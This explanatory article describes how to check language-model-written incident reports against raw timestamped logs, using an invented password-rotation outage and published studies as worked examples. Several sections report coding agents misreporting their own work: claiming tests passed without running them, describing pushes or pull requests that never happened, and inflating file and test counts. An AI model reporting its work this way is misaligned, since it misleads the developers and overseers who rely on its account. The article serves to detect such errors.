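# Verifying AI-generated incident reports against raw timestamped system logs

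## What an incident report says and what a log records

An incident report describes what happened during an outage, a security breach or a piece of work on a computer system, when and why it happened, and what effect it had. Programs on the system can write a short timestamped entry when they start up, reject a password or raise an alert. The raw log is the collection of these entries before anyone filters, summarises or edits them. Language models now draft many incident reports, and their drafts often contain errors. Verifying such a report means comparing its statements, one at a time, with the log entries that would show each to be true or false. The checker is the person or other model that makes these comparisons.

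There are few other ways to check an incident report. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Lorin Hochstein points out that tests catch faulty code, and that a wrong diagnosis during an outage fails to end it. An incident report can have the right form and still be wrong, with "no obvious test for correctness". Hochstein does not mind engineers using a model to gather the material, but objects to letting it write the text, because the work of writing makes an engineer notice when an explanation does not fit the evidence. Comparing the draft with the log restores some of that work.

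### Who drafts reports with language models

Operations teams have a motive to use AI for incident reports because writing them takes time. Carrier Management (2026) reported a survey by NeuBird AI, a vendor of AI tools for this work, in which 36% of teams said they spent five to ten hours a week on incident reports and post-mortems (another name for the same document). It is less clear how widely AI is used, since 74% of executives in the survey said their organisations were actively using it on incidents, but only 39% of engineers said the same.

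Amazon Web Services (AWS) added a report generator to its monitoring service, Amazon CloudWatch, in October 2025. The reports include an executive summary, a timeline, an impact assessment and recommendations (*Amazon CloudWatch introduces interactive incident reporting*, 2025). The user first runs an investigation and accepts at least one hypothesis about the incident, which "doesn't need to be 100% accurate" (AWS, *Generate incident reports*). The software then breaks the collected data into small items that AWS calls facts. Before generating the report, the user can view the evidence behind each fact, edit the fact or add new ones (AWS, *Generate a report from an investigation*).

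AWS's *Understanding AI-derived facts in incident reports* uses "fact" for anything the AI system classifies as objectively true or highly probable. It also calls for people to validate the system's hypotheses before they become facts, and advises readers to treat even the facts as starting points for investigation. A reader of a finished report cannot tell from the label "fact" whether anyone looked at the evidence.

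Other teams use general-purpose agents, which are models that can run commands and queries on their own. Krafton, the publisher of the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, has coding agents draft post-mortems for its human responders, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that added a written diagnosis to the ticket less than fourteen minutes after a night-time alarm and left the decision to the on-call engineer.

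Security responders use similar tools. Copilot in Microsoft Defender, a security console, drafts a report from the timestamped actions of analysts and automated rules, and from the analysts' comments. According to Microsoft's documentation, in 2024 the feature did not yet cover live response commands, which analysts run remotely on an affected machine, and a report on an unresolved incident reflected only part of the response. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, a 2026 paper, treats feeding raw security logs to a model as impractical. In its design, software first queries the logs for signs of compromise, computes totals and gives the model only the selected pieces. If the queries miss something, the report will miss it too, and a checker who looks only at the model's input will not detect the omission.

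Coding agents also report on their own work. After editing files and running commands, they send the developer a message about what they did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that this message often becomes the main account of the work because developers rarely follow each step.

### Summarising other systems, or describing one's own actions

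A model that summarises other systems' logs took no part in the incident and only reads the logs and selects what to report. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests this task by giving a model a synthetic log of 56,000 entries on average. The model must infer how the system fits together, describe the incident phase by phase, and give a diagnosis with a root cause, a chain of failure, evidence and a level of confidence. The reference answers average 2,400 words, so they cannot mention most of the entries. When such a model makes an error, it has misread or overlooked something in a log that a checker can also read.

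An agent that reports on its own actions is both the author and the subject of the report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish three records that a session leaves behind: the agent's stated plan, the tool calls it executed, and its closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report. The surrounding software writes the tool-call record, which lists the agent's commands and queries and what they returned, as the agent makes the calls, so this record can be used to check the other two.

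Some systems also keep recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Because the model writes this text too, it is closer to the report than to the log. There is often very little of it. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 670 contained any, with a median length of 40 characters. They interpret such short passages as summaries of the reasoning rather than a word-for-word record.

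The two kinds of report can overlap. Somarouthu's agent uses 96.9% of its tool calls for reading. Its tool-call record shows which logs it consulted and what its queries returned before it wrote that responses to customers were stalling. Checking whether the responses did stall requires the service's own logs.

### What a log entry contains

In *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) define a log as a record of the events within an organisation's computing assets, made up of entries that each concern a specific event. They define an event as an "observable occurrence". In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on log analysis with language models, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) count application, system, security, shell, build, test and console records as runtime logs, but not performance metrics,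 support tickets or incident summaries on their own. A chart of response times may therefore be good evidence about an outage without being a log. A tool-call record belongs with the logs because software writes it during the work.

OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, an open specification, gives a log entry twelve possible fields. One records when the event occurred, according to the clock on the machine where it happened, and another records when the collecting software observed it. Others hold the severity (from debugging detail to a fatal crash), the message, a description of the source, and an identifier shared by all entries from the same request. Ten of the twelve fields are optional, including the time of the event. Rules for security records require more. The control reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3* requires each record to establish what type of event occurred, when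 and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and which people or systems were involved.

Neither list includes a cause or an intention. A programmer can put a reason into the message text, but that is a guess, made in advance, about why that line of code would run. Totals and durations are usually missing too, because each entry covers a single event, so someone has to calculate them from the entries. A log also doesn't normally record things that did not happen.

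### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A company runs an online service on three servers, api-1, api-2 and api-3, which log in to a shared database with a password. One night that password is due for rotation, that is, replacement with a new one. The log, in condensed form and with times in UTC, looks like this:

| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | database | password rotated |
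| 02:10:31 | api-2 | first login failure |
| 02:10:31 to 02:25:10 | api-1 and api-2 | 412 login failures in all |
| 02:16:12 | alerting system | on-call engineer alerted |
| 02:24:05 | api-1 | restarted |
| 02:24:50 | api-2 | restarted |
| 02:05 to 02:30 | api-3 | no entries of any kind |

The raw log would contain a separate entry for each of the 412 failures and no entries for api-3. The last row exists only because whoever condensed the log noticed that api-3 had no entries.

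A language model drafts the incident report, which makes seven claims:

1. The password rotation caused the outage.
2. 412 logins failed.
3. The alert reached the on-call engineer within two minutes.
4. Both servers restarted at 02:24.
5. api-3 was unaffected.
6. Nobody accessed customer data.
7. Service had fully recovered by 02:25.

### Kinds of claim

A claim is one statement in a report that a checker can test separately from the rest. One sentence can contain several claims. The sample output in Datadog's *get an ai generated incident postmortem* includes this summary: "A database failover caused a 30-minute service outage affecting 5% of users." The sentence contains four claims, any of which could be wrong while the others are right: that a failover (a switch to a standby machine) took place, that it caused the outage, that the outage lasted 30 minutes, and that it affected 5% of users.

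Claims also differ in what they ask of the log:

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | In the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Action | someone or something did a particular thing | 4 |
| Time | when it happened, or how long it took | 3, 4, 7 |
| Count | how many | 2 |
| Outcome | the state of affairs afterwards | 7 |
| Cause | why it happened | 1 |
| Scope | how far the effects reached | 5 |
| "This did not happen" | the absence of an event | 5, 6 |

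Claims about actions and times can be checked most directly against the log, since one or two entries may be enough. Checking a count requires every entry of the relevant kind and agreement about what to count. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues created four new to-do files and reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed ten files, the original six and the four additions.

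Claims about outcomes are harder to check against a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the claims in their agents' reports and found that 62.7% were about actions, 32.0% about outcomes and 5.3% about things the agent had not done. In their view, outcome claims are the ones readers most need to check, yet a log of actions confirms them least directly. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent sent out a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The record of a passed health check was accurate, but the check had run on the older version.

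Claims about scope are prone to the same kind of error, because readers can mistake evidence about one part of a system for evidence about all of it. For claims about cause, the log shows at most the order of events and some links between them, and the rest is inference. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates models very highly at reading logs but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation.

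A claim that something did not happen can be easy or nearly impossible to test, depending on the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count an agent's statement that it did not modify a file as supported when no entry involves that file. This rule is reasonable for a tool-call record that lists every call. Most logs are not that complete, so the checker first has to determine whether the event would have left an entry.

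### Four verdicts

The entries that would show a claim to be true or false are its source records. After comparing the two, the checker gives one of four verdicts:

- **Supported:** the records show what the claim asserts.
- **Contradicted:** the records show otherwise.
- **Unsupported:** the claim goes beyond what the records show.
- **Undetermined:** the records needed are missing or cannot settle the matter.

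An agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample said it had posted a review comment, and the log contains the command that posts one, so the claim is supported. The count of 14 to-do files is contradicted. Another agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched through the test files but never ran them. That claim is unsupported because nothing the agent did could have shown whether the tests passed. If part of that session's tool-call record were missing, the verdict would be undetermined, because the missing part could include a test run. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims, of which 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work.

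Published studies use these words differently. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave their human coders two options, so "unsupported" in their results covers every claim for which the coder found no supporting action. Yang and colleagues distinguish contradicted claims from claims that go beyond their evidence, but combine the two in their overall rate of "unfaithful" reports. Anyone comparing error rates across these studies has to account for these differences in definition.

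All four verdicts describe how a sentence relates to a set of records, not whether it is true. Yang and colleagues say explicitly that a gap in support does not establish falsity, and a supported claim may still be false because logs can be wrong or incomplete. *SLS-Bench* used incidents built for the benchmark, so the real cause of each was known, but in some the cause could be a hardware fault that left no trace in the log. *SLS-Bench* therefore instructed the model writing its reference answers to describe only what the log could reveal. A summary could thus agree perfectly with its log and never mention the fault that caused the incident. AWS similarly warns that CloudWatch data may not cover failures at an outside supplier or network provider.

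### Two directions of checking

Tracing here means following a claim from the incident report back to its source records. In a completeness test, the checker starts from log entries and determines whether the report accounts for them.

Financial auditors make the same distinction but use "tracing" for the opposite direction. In AccountingTools' *Tracing definition*, tracing runs forward from source documents into the accounts, to confirm that nothing was left out, and vouching runs backward from the accounts to the documents. However, Becker's *Vouching Definition* notes that people sometimes use "vouching" for any comparison of one item with another. This report uses "tracing" for what auditors call vouching and treats what they call tracing as a completeness test.

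The direction of the check matters because each direction finds errors that the other misses. Tracing looks in the log for events that the report claims, such as the alert within two minutes (claim 3) in the invented incident. It can expose an event that the model made up, but not one that the report leaves out, because there is no sentence to start from. A completeness test looks in the report for events recorded in the log, such as the restart of api-2 at 02:24:50, so it finds omissions but misses made-up events.

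## Tracing one claim to its source records

To trace a claim, a reviewer starts with one statement in the incident report and works toward a verdict that another person can reproduce. Claim 3 in the invented report, that the alert reached the on-call engineer within two minutes, is a good first example because the reviewer needs only two log entries to test it.

### The procedure, followed through one claim

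The checker first splits the report into single claims and decides what each one means. For example, "within two minutes" has no stated starting point. The natural reading is two minutes from the first login failure, and the checker records that reading because a different one could change the verdict.

Before opening the log, the checker also states which records would show the claim to be true or false. For claim 3, the checker needs the entries for the first failure and the alert. If they are more than 120 seconds apart, the claim is false. A large log nearly always contains something that looks like support, and a checker who hasn't decided in advance what counts as evidence can easily accept it.

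The checker then searches the raw log, not an extract that the drafting model chose. Suppose the model had quoted a login failure at 02:14:30 and called it the first. A checker who relied on that quotation would calculate a delay of 1 minute 42 seconds and pass the claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that keeps raw records separate from a model's interpretation of them. The software copies the record of an agent's session unchanged, and a model then builds a graph on top of it that links claims to evidence. Because that interpretation may be wrong, a reviewer can always open the records underneath.

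Where a checker searches can also change the verdict. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked ten claims by an agent that it had fixed a piece of code. One fix seemed to be missing because they had searched only two directories. A file with the right name and the right code was in a third.

A candidate entry has to match the claim on five points: who or what acted, what it acted on, when, how many, and how far the effect reached. An alert to the same engineer at 02:11 about a full disk would match claim 3 on everything except its object, so it would not count. The matching entry is timestamped 02:16:12. The first login failure came at 02:10:31, so the delay was 5 minutes 41 seconds and the verdict on claim 3 is "contradicted". The delay is even longer if counted from the password rotation. The two entries come from different machines, but their clocks would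 have to disagree by more than 3 minutes 41 seconds for the claim to be true.

Finally, the checker saves enough for someone else to repeat the work. For claim 3 the file might look like this, with invented entry numbers:

| Item | Saved for claim 3 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The alert reached the on-call engineer within two minutes |
| Reading | Two minutes from the first login failure on any server |
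| Logs searched | api-1, api-2, api-3 and the alerting system, 02:00 to 02:30 UTC |
| Version | Checksum of the exported log file |
| Queries | Earliest login failure; all alerts to the on-call engineer |
| Records found | api-2 entry 50417 (02:10:31); alerting entry 883 (02:16:12) |
| Calculation | 5 minutes 41 seconds |
| Verdict | Contradicted |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches.

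Lei and Lei marked a fix as absent, but the code turned out to be inside the area they had searched. Because they had not saved the query, they could not say what test the code had failed, and they now list the verdict as "not reproducible".

The record identifiers are just as important. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws 64 cases from the saved logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave its source as "in-3". That label could refer to any of the agent's inputs, and only a table linking these labels to records can show that it means the bill.

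Yun and colleagues withheld that table and asked two models which records the agent had cited. In 28 cases the answer depended on the table, so the right response was to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source in 26 of them. It was correct in 22, but Yun and colleagues count all 26 answers as unsupported because the evidence supplied gave no way to tell the correct guesses from the wrong ones. With the table, Sonnet gave a supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table, declining when necessary.

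A checker's file that cites "entry 3" without keeping the numbered list has the same defect. Yun and colleagues also recommend noting which version of the evidence each verdict rests on, since an answer that was a guess can become a finding once a missing table turns up. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, build a similar rule into an automated checker, which rejects any claim whose cited source it cannot retrieve.

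### Verdicts on the seven claims

The same procedure gives these results for the whole of the invented report:

| Claim | Records needed | What the log shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The password rotation caused the outage | The rotation, the failures and evidence linking them | Failures began 27 seconds after the rotation | Unsupported |
| 2. 412 logins failed | Every login-failure entry | 412 entries from api-1 and api-2 | Supported |
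| 3. The alert reached the on-call engineer within two minutes | First failure and alert | A delay of 5 minutes 41 seconds | Contradicted |
| 4. Both servers restarted at 02:24 | A restart entry for each server | Restarts at 02:24:05 and 02:24:50 | Supported |
| 5. api-3 was unaffected | Entries showing api-3 at work during the outage | No entries of any kind | Undetermined |
| 6. Nobody accessed customer data | A complete record of who read the data | No record of data access | Undetermined |
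| 7. Service had fully recovered by 02:25 | Successful logins after the last failure | Failures ended at 02:25:10 | Unsupported |

Claim 2 passes as a count of recorded login attempts. The same 412 entries would not support "412 customers were locked out", because a server that cannot reach its database may retry every few seconds and log a failure each time.

Claim 4 passes if "both servers" means api-1 and api-2 and "02:24" means any time within that minute. The checker has to read "02:25" in claim 7 the same way. A login failed at 02:25:10, which contradicts claim 7 if the time is read to the second. Read to the minute, the failures did end in time, but the log still doesn't support the whole claim. No entry shows a successful login on api-1 or api-2, and the failures could have stopped because the servers made no login attempts after restarting. The word "fully" also covers api-3, and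 the log shows nothing about that server.

A missing log entry is evidence that an event did not happen only if the event would have been logged. The lack of entries from api-3 could mean that the server was idle or switched off, that it had crashed, or that its entries never reached the central log. Claim 6 has a similar problem. The log covers password changes, failed logins and restarts, so it would not show someone reading customer records with a valid password.

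Unsupported and undetermined claims need different fixes. The writer can fix claim 7 now by cutting it back to what the log shows: "Login failures stopped at 02:25:10." Checking claims 5 and 6 requires more records. Entries may survive on api-3's own disk, and the database may keep a separate audit log of who read what. If no such records exist, the report should say that these two points are unknown.

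### Outcomes need a record of a check

Claim 7 fails in a way typical of claims about outcomes. An action can leave its own record, such as a command in the tool-call record, but an outcome is logged only if a person or program checks it and the result is saved. The source record for an outcome claim is therefore the record of that check.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich show the difference in a set of claims that they judged by hand against the logs of coding sessions:

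| Agent's statement | What the log shows | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions, in which every command is a text search of test files | Unsupported |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and two commands that display changes; no push | Unsupported |
| "Created PR #117." | Eleven calls inspecting an automated build, then file reads; no command that creates a pull request | Unsupported |
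| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |
| "Posted PR review comment on PR #22." | One command that posts a review comment | Supported |

To push is to send changes to a shared copy of the code, and a pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge them. The statements about pushing, creating, committing and posting describe actions, so a checker can settle each by looking for the matching command. "All tests pass" describes an outcome. To support it, the log has to contain both the command that ran the tests and the result, because the tests might have failed.

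Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same gap in claims about numbers. Agents reported "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" after sessions in which the log shows a handful of edits and a commit, and no basis for the figure. They think the agent did not make these claims up from nothing and may well have believed it had reached the state it described, but wrote as if it had observed itself reaching it. They suggest that software for reviewing agents' work should link each outcome claim to the action that verified it and mark claims that have no such action.

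That requires a rule for what counts as verifying. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) accepts running tests, running the finished program on a real input, sending a request to the service, or inspecting the file or process in question. It does not accept a remark that the result looks correct, or the command an agent uses to declare its task complete. A narrow check counts, but only for the property it tests. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) warns against a "proxy", a weaker check that a wrong result could also pass. For claim 7, checking only the two restart entries would be a proxy, because a server can restart and still be unable to log in. In the invented incident, the failures continued for 20 seconds after the second restart.

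A passing test also covers only part of a program. Kim and colleagues followed an agent that added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. In its closing status, the agent mentioned one passing test run. The session record contains two, because the agent noticed after the first run that the function mishandled missing points, fixed it and tested again. The first run tested whether the route visited its stops in the right order, and the second added a test of the repair. LEDGER's graph uses one type of link for evidence that supports a claim and another for a check on a piece of work, so a reviewer can see how much of the function each run covered.

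The check also has to cover the right object. In Yang and colleagues' case, the health check ran on an older version. Jones describes a larger example in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet company, replaced the credentials that its storage service, R2, used to reach stored data. At 20:19 UTC they ran the commands to install the new credentials but left out the option that selects the production system, so the credentials went to a development copy. The engineers believed production was now using the new credentials and removed the old ones at 20:37.

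A record of those commands would have supported the claim "we deployed the new credentials" but not "production is using the new credentials". At that time, the engineers had no easy way to see which credentials production was using. Cloudflare has since added the last characters of the credential's identifier to the service's log entries, so the logs now record which credential is in use. Staff must match those characters before they delete an old credential.

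### Why one event following another is not enough

Claim 1 is that the password rotation caused the outage. The log shows a rotation at 02:10:04 and a first failure at 02:10:31. The claim requires this order, but the order doesn't prove it, because another change just before 02:10:31 could also have caused the failures. Companies often schedule maintenance at night, and the same job might have changed a firewall rule or lowered the database's connection limit.

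The 27-second gap is weaker evidence of a causal link than it seems. In the Cloudflare outage, availability first visibly dropped 61 minutes after the old credentials were deleted, because the deletion took time to spread through the storage system. A search limited to the last few minutes before the drop would have missed the cause.

A causal claim becomes much stronger if the records show a mechanism, the steps by which the change led to the failure. For claim 1, the failure entries might list "wrong password" as the reason, and the configuration of api-1 and api-2 might show that both still held the old password. At Cloudflare, the engineers found the mechanism at 22:36, when they read the production system's release history and saw that the new credentials had never reached it.

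Comparing the failure with similar cases can also help. If api-3 had received the new password in advance and kept logging in normally, the password would be a much more likely cause than the firewall. That comparison is impossible without entries from api-3, but earlier rotations might serve instead. If ten of them caused no failures, something besides the rotation must have been different this time. In the Cloudflare outage, all attempts to write data failed, while operations that involved only metadata (information about stored files, not their contents) continued to work. That pattern fits a fault in the storage system's credentials and would be hard to explain if the whole service had been overloaded.

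The most direct evidence comes from reversing the change and seeing whether the failure stops. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected that the new credentials were not spreading through the storage system. At 22:15 they created another set to force the process, but nothing had improved five minutes later, which counted against that explanation. At 22:45 they installed credentials on the correct production system, and availability recovered.

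Between those two attempts, at 22:30, they installed fresh credentials to test whether the earlier ones had been faulty, but again left out the option for the production system. The service did not recover. Taken at face value, that result would have wrongly ruled out the earlier credentials as the cause. A reversal test is informative only if a record shows that the change reached its target.

The invented incident contains something close to a reversal, since the failures ended soon after both servers restarted. The servers may read the password only when they start, in which case the restarts would have given them the new one. But restarting a server also closes stuck connections and frees memory, so the restarts could have fixed any of several other faults. Loading the new password without a restart would have been a cleaner test. As things stand, the claim is unsupported, and the report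 could say: "Login failures began 27 seconds after the password rotation and ended shortly after both servers restarted."

A checker can recognise some wrong diagnoses from the log alone. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on simulated cloud failures and listed 16 kinds of reasoning error. Several of these suggest questions for a checker, including whether the supposed cause comes after its effect, whether the cited evidence exists, and whether the component named as the source only recorded the problem. The database password changed, but api-2 recorded the first failure, so naming api-2 as the source for that reason alone would be the last of these mistakes. The study's error rates are a poor guide to current systems because its models included Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, but the questions are still useful for checking any report,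 whether a person or an AI wrote it.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes another error, in which a model gives the symptom instead of the cause. Descriptions of root causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. Models tended to reproduce A and miss B. In one case, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, made file uploads fail, but the model blamed a "backend service, API, or database". When a report contains a sentence such as "The outage was caused by login failures", tracing can make it look supported, because 412 entries show that the failures happened, though none shows why.

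### Log-Insight: percentages that engineers can re-query

Tracing a claim is quicker if the report already points to its evidence. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used at Huawei that prints figures from the log beneath its conclusions. A half-hour incident there can produce more than two million log lines, but the language model accepts 46,000 characters per request, so ordinary software does most of the processing before the model receives any input. It samples the log, groups similar messages, and looks for values that are unusually common in entries about errors.

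For each value v of a field, such as a server address, the software compares two proportions. P(v | error) is the share of error entries that contain the value, and P(v | success) is the share of success entries that do. It flags the value if both of these conditions hold:

- P(v | error) > 0.01
- P(v | error) ÷ (P(v | success) + ε) > 3

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In one incident, a host address appeared in 15.3% of error entries and in none of the success entries. The report's "Forensic Evidence" section prints the field, the value, both percentages and their ratio exactly as the software computed them. Engineers can query the log database for the same figures in under 30 seconds. According to Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues, the operations team named this as its main reason for being willing to use the system.

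Log-Insight was tested ten times on each of 11 past incidents. It listed the correct cause among its first three suggestions in over 90% of the 110 runs and omitted it in four. The evaluation measured how high the correct cause ranked, not whether the supporting evidence in the reports was accurate.

The printed percentages make counts easy to trace, but they don't establish cause, which is harder to verify. A host that appears only in error entries may have caused the fault or been affected by it. In the invented incident, all 412 failures came from api-1 and api-2. An engineer could confirm that in seconds without learning anything about the password or whether api-3 was working.

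The software deliberately samples more error entries, and it spreads the sample across message types so that common ones do not crowd out rare ones. A percentage calculated from this sample may therefore differ from the percentage in the full log. A checker who re-runs the query and gets a different number has to find out which entries each figure covers before calling the report wrong.

A report can also draw conclusions that don't follow from its own evidence. In two of the four runs that missed the cause, and in several that ranked it third or lower, the software had found the right signal and passed it to the model, but the model gave more weight to a different explanation. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues are testing a step that makes the model first list which evidence supports each claim. Until something like this works, an engineer who verifies the figures still has to check that the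 conclusion follows from them.

### DeepFaith: a score for matched claims

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, turn tracing into a number. Their system writes reports on simulated attacks in which an intruder moves through a company's network in stages. A language model receives a structured set of evidence and drafts the report. Software then splits the draft into claims, compares them with the evidence and calculates a faithfulness score:

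F = (1 ÷ |φ(y)|) × Σ 1[c ∈ ψ(E)], summed over every claim c in φ(y)

In this formula, y is the report, φ(y) is the set of claims in it, and |φ(y)| is the number of claims. E is the evidence, and ψ(E) is the set of facts drawn from it. The bracketed term equals 1 if the claim matches one of those facts and 0 otherwise, so F is the share of claims that match. If F is below 0.8, the model writes the report again.

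The full system reached an average F of 0.92. The same model scored 0.68 when given the evidence without the structure or instructions to use only that evidence, and reports filled in from a fixed template scored 0.72. Phan and colleagues also report that the rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but this is the same result, because that rate equals 1 − F. Without the final check and rewriting, the system still scored 0.86, so most of the improvement came from how it presents the evidence to the model. The model was LLaMA-2-13B, which is several generations old. A current model might score well above 0.68 without the system and improve less with it.

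The evidence used to calculate the score, F, comes from an automated defence system rather than the raw logs. It consists of the system's estimate of the attack stage, its chosen defensive action and the reasons for it, a selection of important events, and a list of key times. In the worked example, the system gives a probability of 0.78 that the intruder is moving from one machine to another. If that estimate is wrong, a report that repeats it still matches the evidence and earns full credit. A true statement about an event the system did not select would count as unsupported, because that event is missing from the evidence. F therefore measures how closely a report agrees with the defence system, so a checker would still have to trace that system's conclusions to the underlying host and network logs.

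The threshold of 0.8 also allows reports to pass with unmatched claims. In Phan and colleagues' worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, although about one in six of its claims has no match. All claims count equally, however much depends on them, so a report with seven claims passes if six of them match (6 ÷ 7 = 0.86), even if the seventh is "Nobody accessed customer data". The invented report has two supported claims out of seven and would score 0.29 against its raw log.

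DeepFaith scores the timeline separately. Its time score is the share of events in the report whose timestamp appears in the list of key times:

C = (1 ÷ n) × Σ 1[timestamp(eᵢ) ∈ I], summed over the n events in the report

Here eᵢ is one event and I is the list of permitted times. The average rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the formula only tests whether a time is on the list, and does not test whether it belongs to the event beside it. Suppose the list for the invented incident contains the times of the rotation, the first failure, the alert and the two restarts. A report could then give this timeline:

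- 02:10:04, password rotated
- 02:10:31, on-call engineer alerted
- 02:24:05, api-1 restarted

All three times are on the list, so C equals 1. They are also in chronological order, which DeepFaith requires separately. But the alert has the timestamp of the first login failure, so a reader would conclude that the engineer heard of the problem immediately. The faithfulness score might not catch the error either, because it is defined using events and times from separate parts of the evidence. A stricter score would give credit only when an event and its time match the same log entry, so the alert at 02:10:31 would fail.

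## Which claims fail when they are checked

More than a third of the coding-agent reports that Yang and colleagues sampled contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. When users caught such a claim, it usually overstated what the agent had achieved. Research on outage reports is less direct and comes mainly from SLS-Bench, where models reconstruct the overall failure better than its timeline or the evidence supporting it.

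### Summaries of outage logs

In each of the 90 problems in SLS-Bench, a model must write an incident summary from a log file, which it can search by running Python code. Iakovlev and colleagues tested 14 models and scored their summaries from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 did best with 0.73, just below the 0.75 they treat as the threshold for a reliable reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.61, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5, reached 0.49. These scores are for whole summaries, so 0.73 does not mean 73% of the claims were correct.

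Real production logs with expert summaries are expensive to collect, so Iakovlev and colleagues generated logs from published incident reports. They gathered 343 reports, removed duplicates, and had a language model pick out 90 that described the system, the failure and its course in enough detail. GPT-5.2 turned each report into a structured blueprint that lists the system's components, the messages each one can log, and how often those messages appear as the failure develops. The model then wrote a program that follows the blueprint and prints the log, and wrote the reference answer from the blueprint rather than the finished log.

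One problem uses a 43,368-line log from a 2016 outage at Buildkite, a service that runs automated software builds. Twenty-five minutes in, the database becomes overloaded, the web servers fail their health checks, and users start getting errors. Replacement servers can't start properly because their start-up script needs a version number from the website, which is down. The reference answer identifies the overloaded database but not the cause of the overload, because the log doesn't show it.

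GPT-5.2 also checked the blueprints, programs and reference answers, and sent each one back for correction until it passed ten checks in a row. Iakovlev and colleagues then planted errors in 50 accepted items of each type, and the checks caught 98% of them.

For the grading, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare a summary with the reference answer and choose one of five labels, from "mismatch" (0) to "strong match" (1). The final score is the average of the two. To calibrate these judges, Iakovlev and colleagues prepared five answers with known labels for each of ten problems:

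- a paraphrase of the reference answer (strong match)
- three increasingly damaged versions of that paraphrase (good, partial and weak match)
- an answer about a different incident (mismatch)

GPT-5.2 chose the right label 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 62%. Iakovlev and colleagues still used both, because GPT-5.2 sometimes marked summaries down for harmless extra detail, while Claude was more lenient but missed more real errors. Using judges from two companies also reduces the risk of bias towards one family of models. In a separate test, the judges' scores averaged 0.99 for reworded reference answers and 0.17 for answers that kept most of the wording but changed the meaning.

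The judges also grade seven aspects of each summary separately. The best models score close to the maximum for diagnosis, which covers the main chain of failure. They level off at around 0.7 to 0.8 for timeline progression and for support, which is whether the cited observations back up the conclusions. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the lowest support scores, the model had mostly left out or misread the critical evidence. A checker can therefore expect some reports to describe the failure broadly correctly but cite the wrong log entries as evidence.

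The main weakness of SLS-Bench is that the judges never see the log. Suppose a summary of the invented incident stated that api-2 recorded 287 of the 412 login failures, and the reference answer mentioned only that both servers had many. The judges could not check the figure, and their instructions allow extra detail that fits the reference story. A summary could therefore score well despite several invented numbers. An accurate summary could also lose marks if the reference answer misdescribes the log.

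Iakovlev and colleagues ran a small test of this weakness. One person graded 25 summaries, from five models on five problems, against the logs themselves. The person ranked the models in the same order as the judges did, but gave GPT-5.4 an average of 0.95, compared with the judges' 0.63, partly because the person used a shorter and more lenient set of rules. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the scores.

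The high scores for diagnosis may not carry over to real systems either. Iakovlev and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on 51 problems from OpenRCA, a benchmark that uses production records and asks for the time, component and reason of a failure. At its low reasoning setting, the model scored 0.67 on SLS-Bench but got only 14% of the OpenRCA problems fully right. The two benchmarks grade different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But SLS-Bench's synthetic logs cover only the parts of a system needed to explain the failure, and a real log contains far more unrelated activity that could mislead a model. Models can also go wrong when they have too little evidence. In *CloudIR-Bench*, they worked from incident reports with limited outside evidence and sometimes invented plausible causes.

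GPT-5.4 scored higher when it could search more. On 30 of the SLS-Bench problems, it scored 0.58 at its high setting when it could run code five times, 0.70 with 25 runs and 0.71 with 50. Models released since these tests would probably score higher overall, but that would not show that their evidence is as good as their diagnoses.

### How often coding agents' reports fail

Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They selected one report per session where they could, which gave them 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool-call records to find unfaithful claims (contradicted or unsupported ones), and another verified the result.

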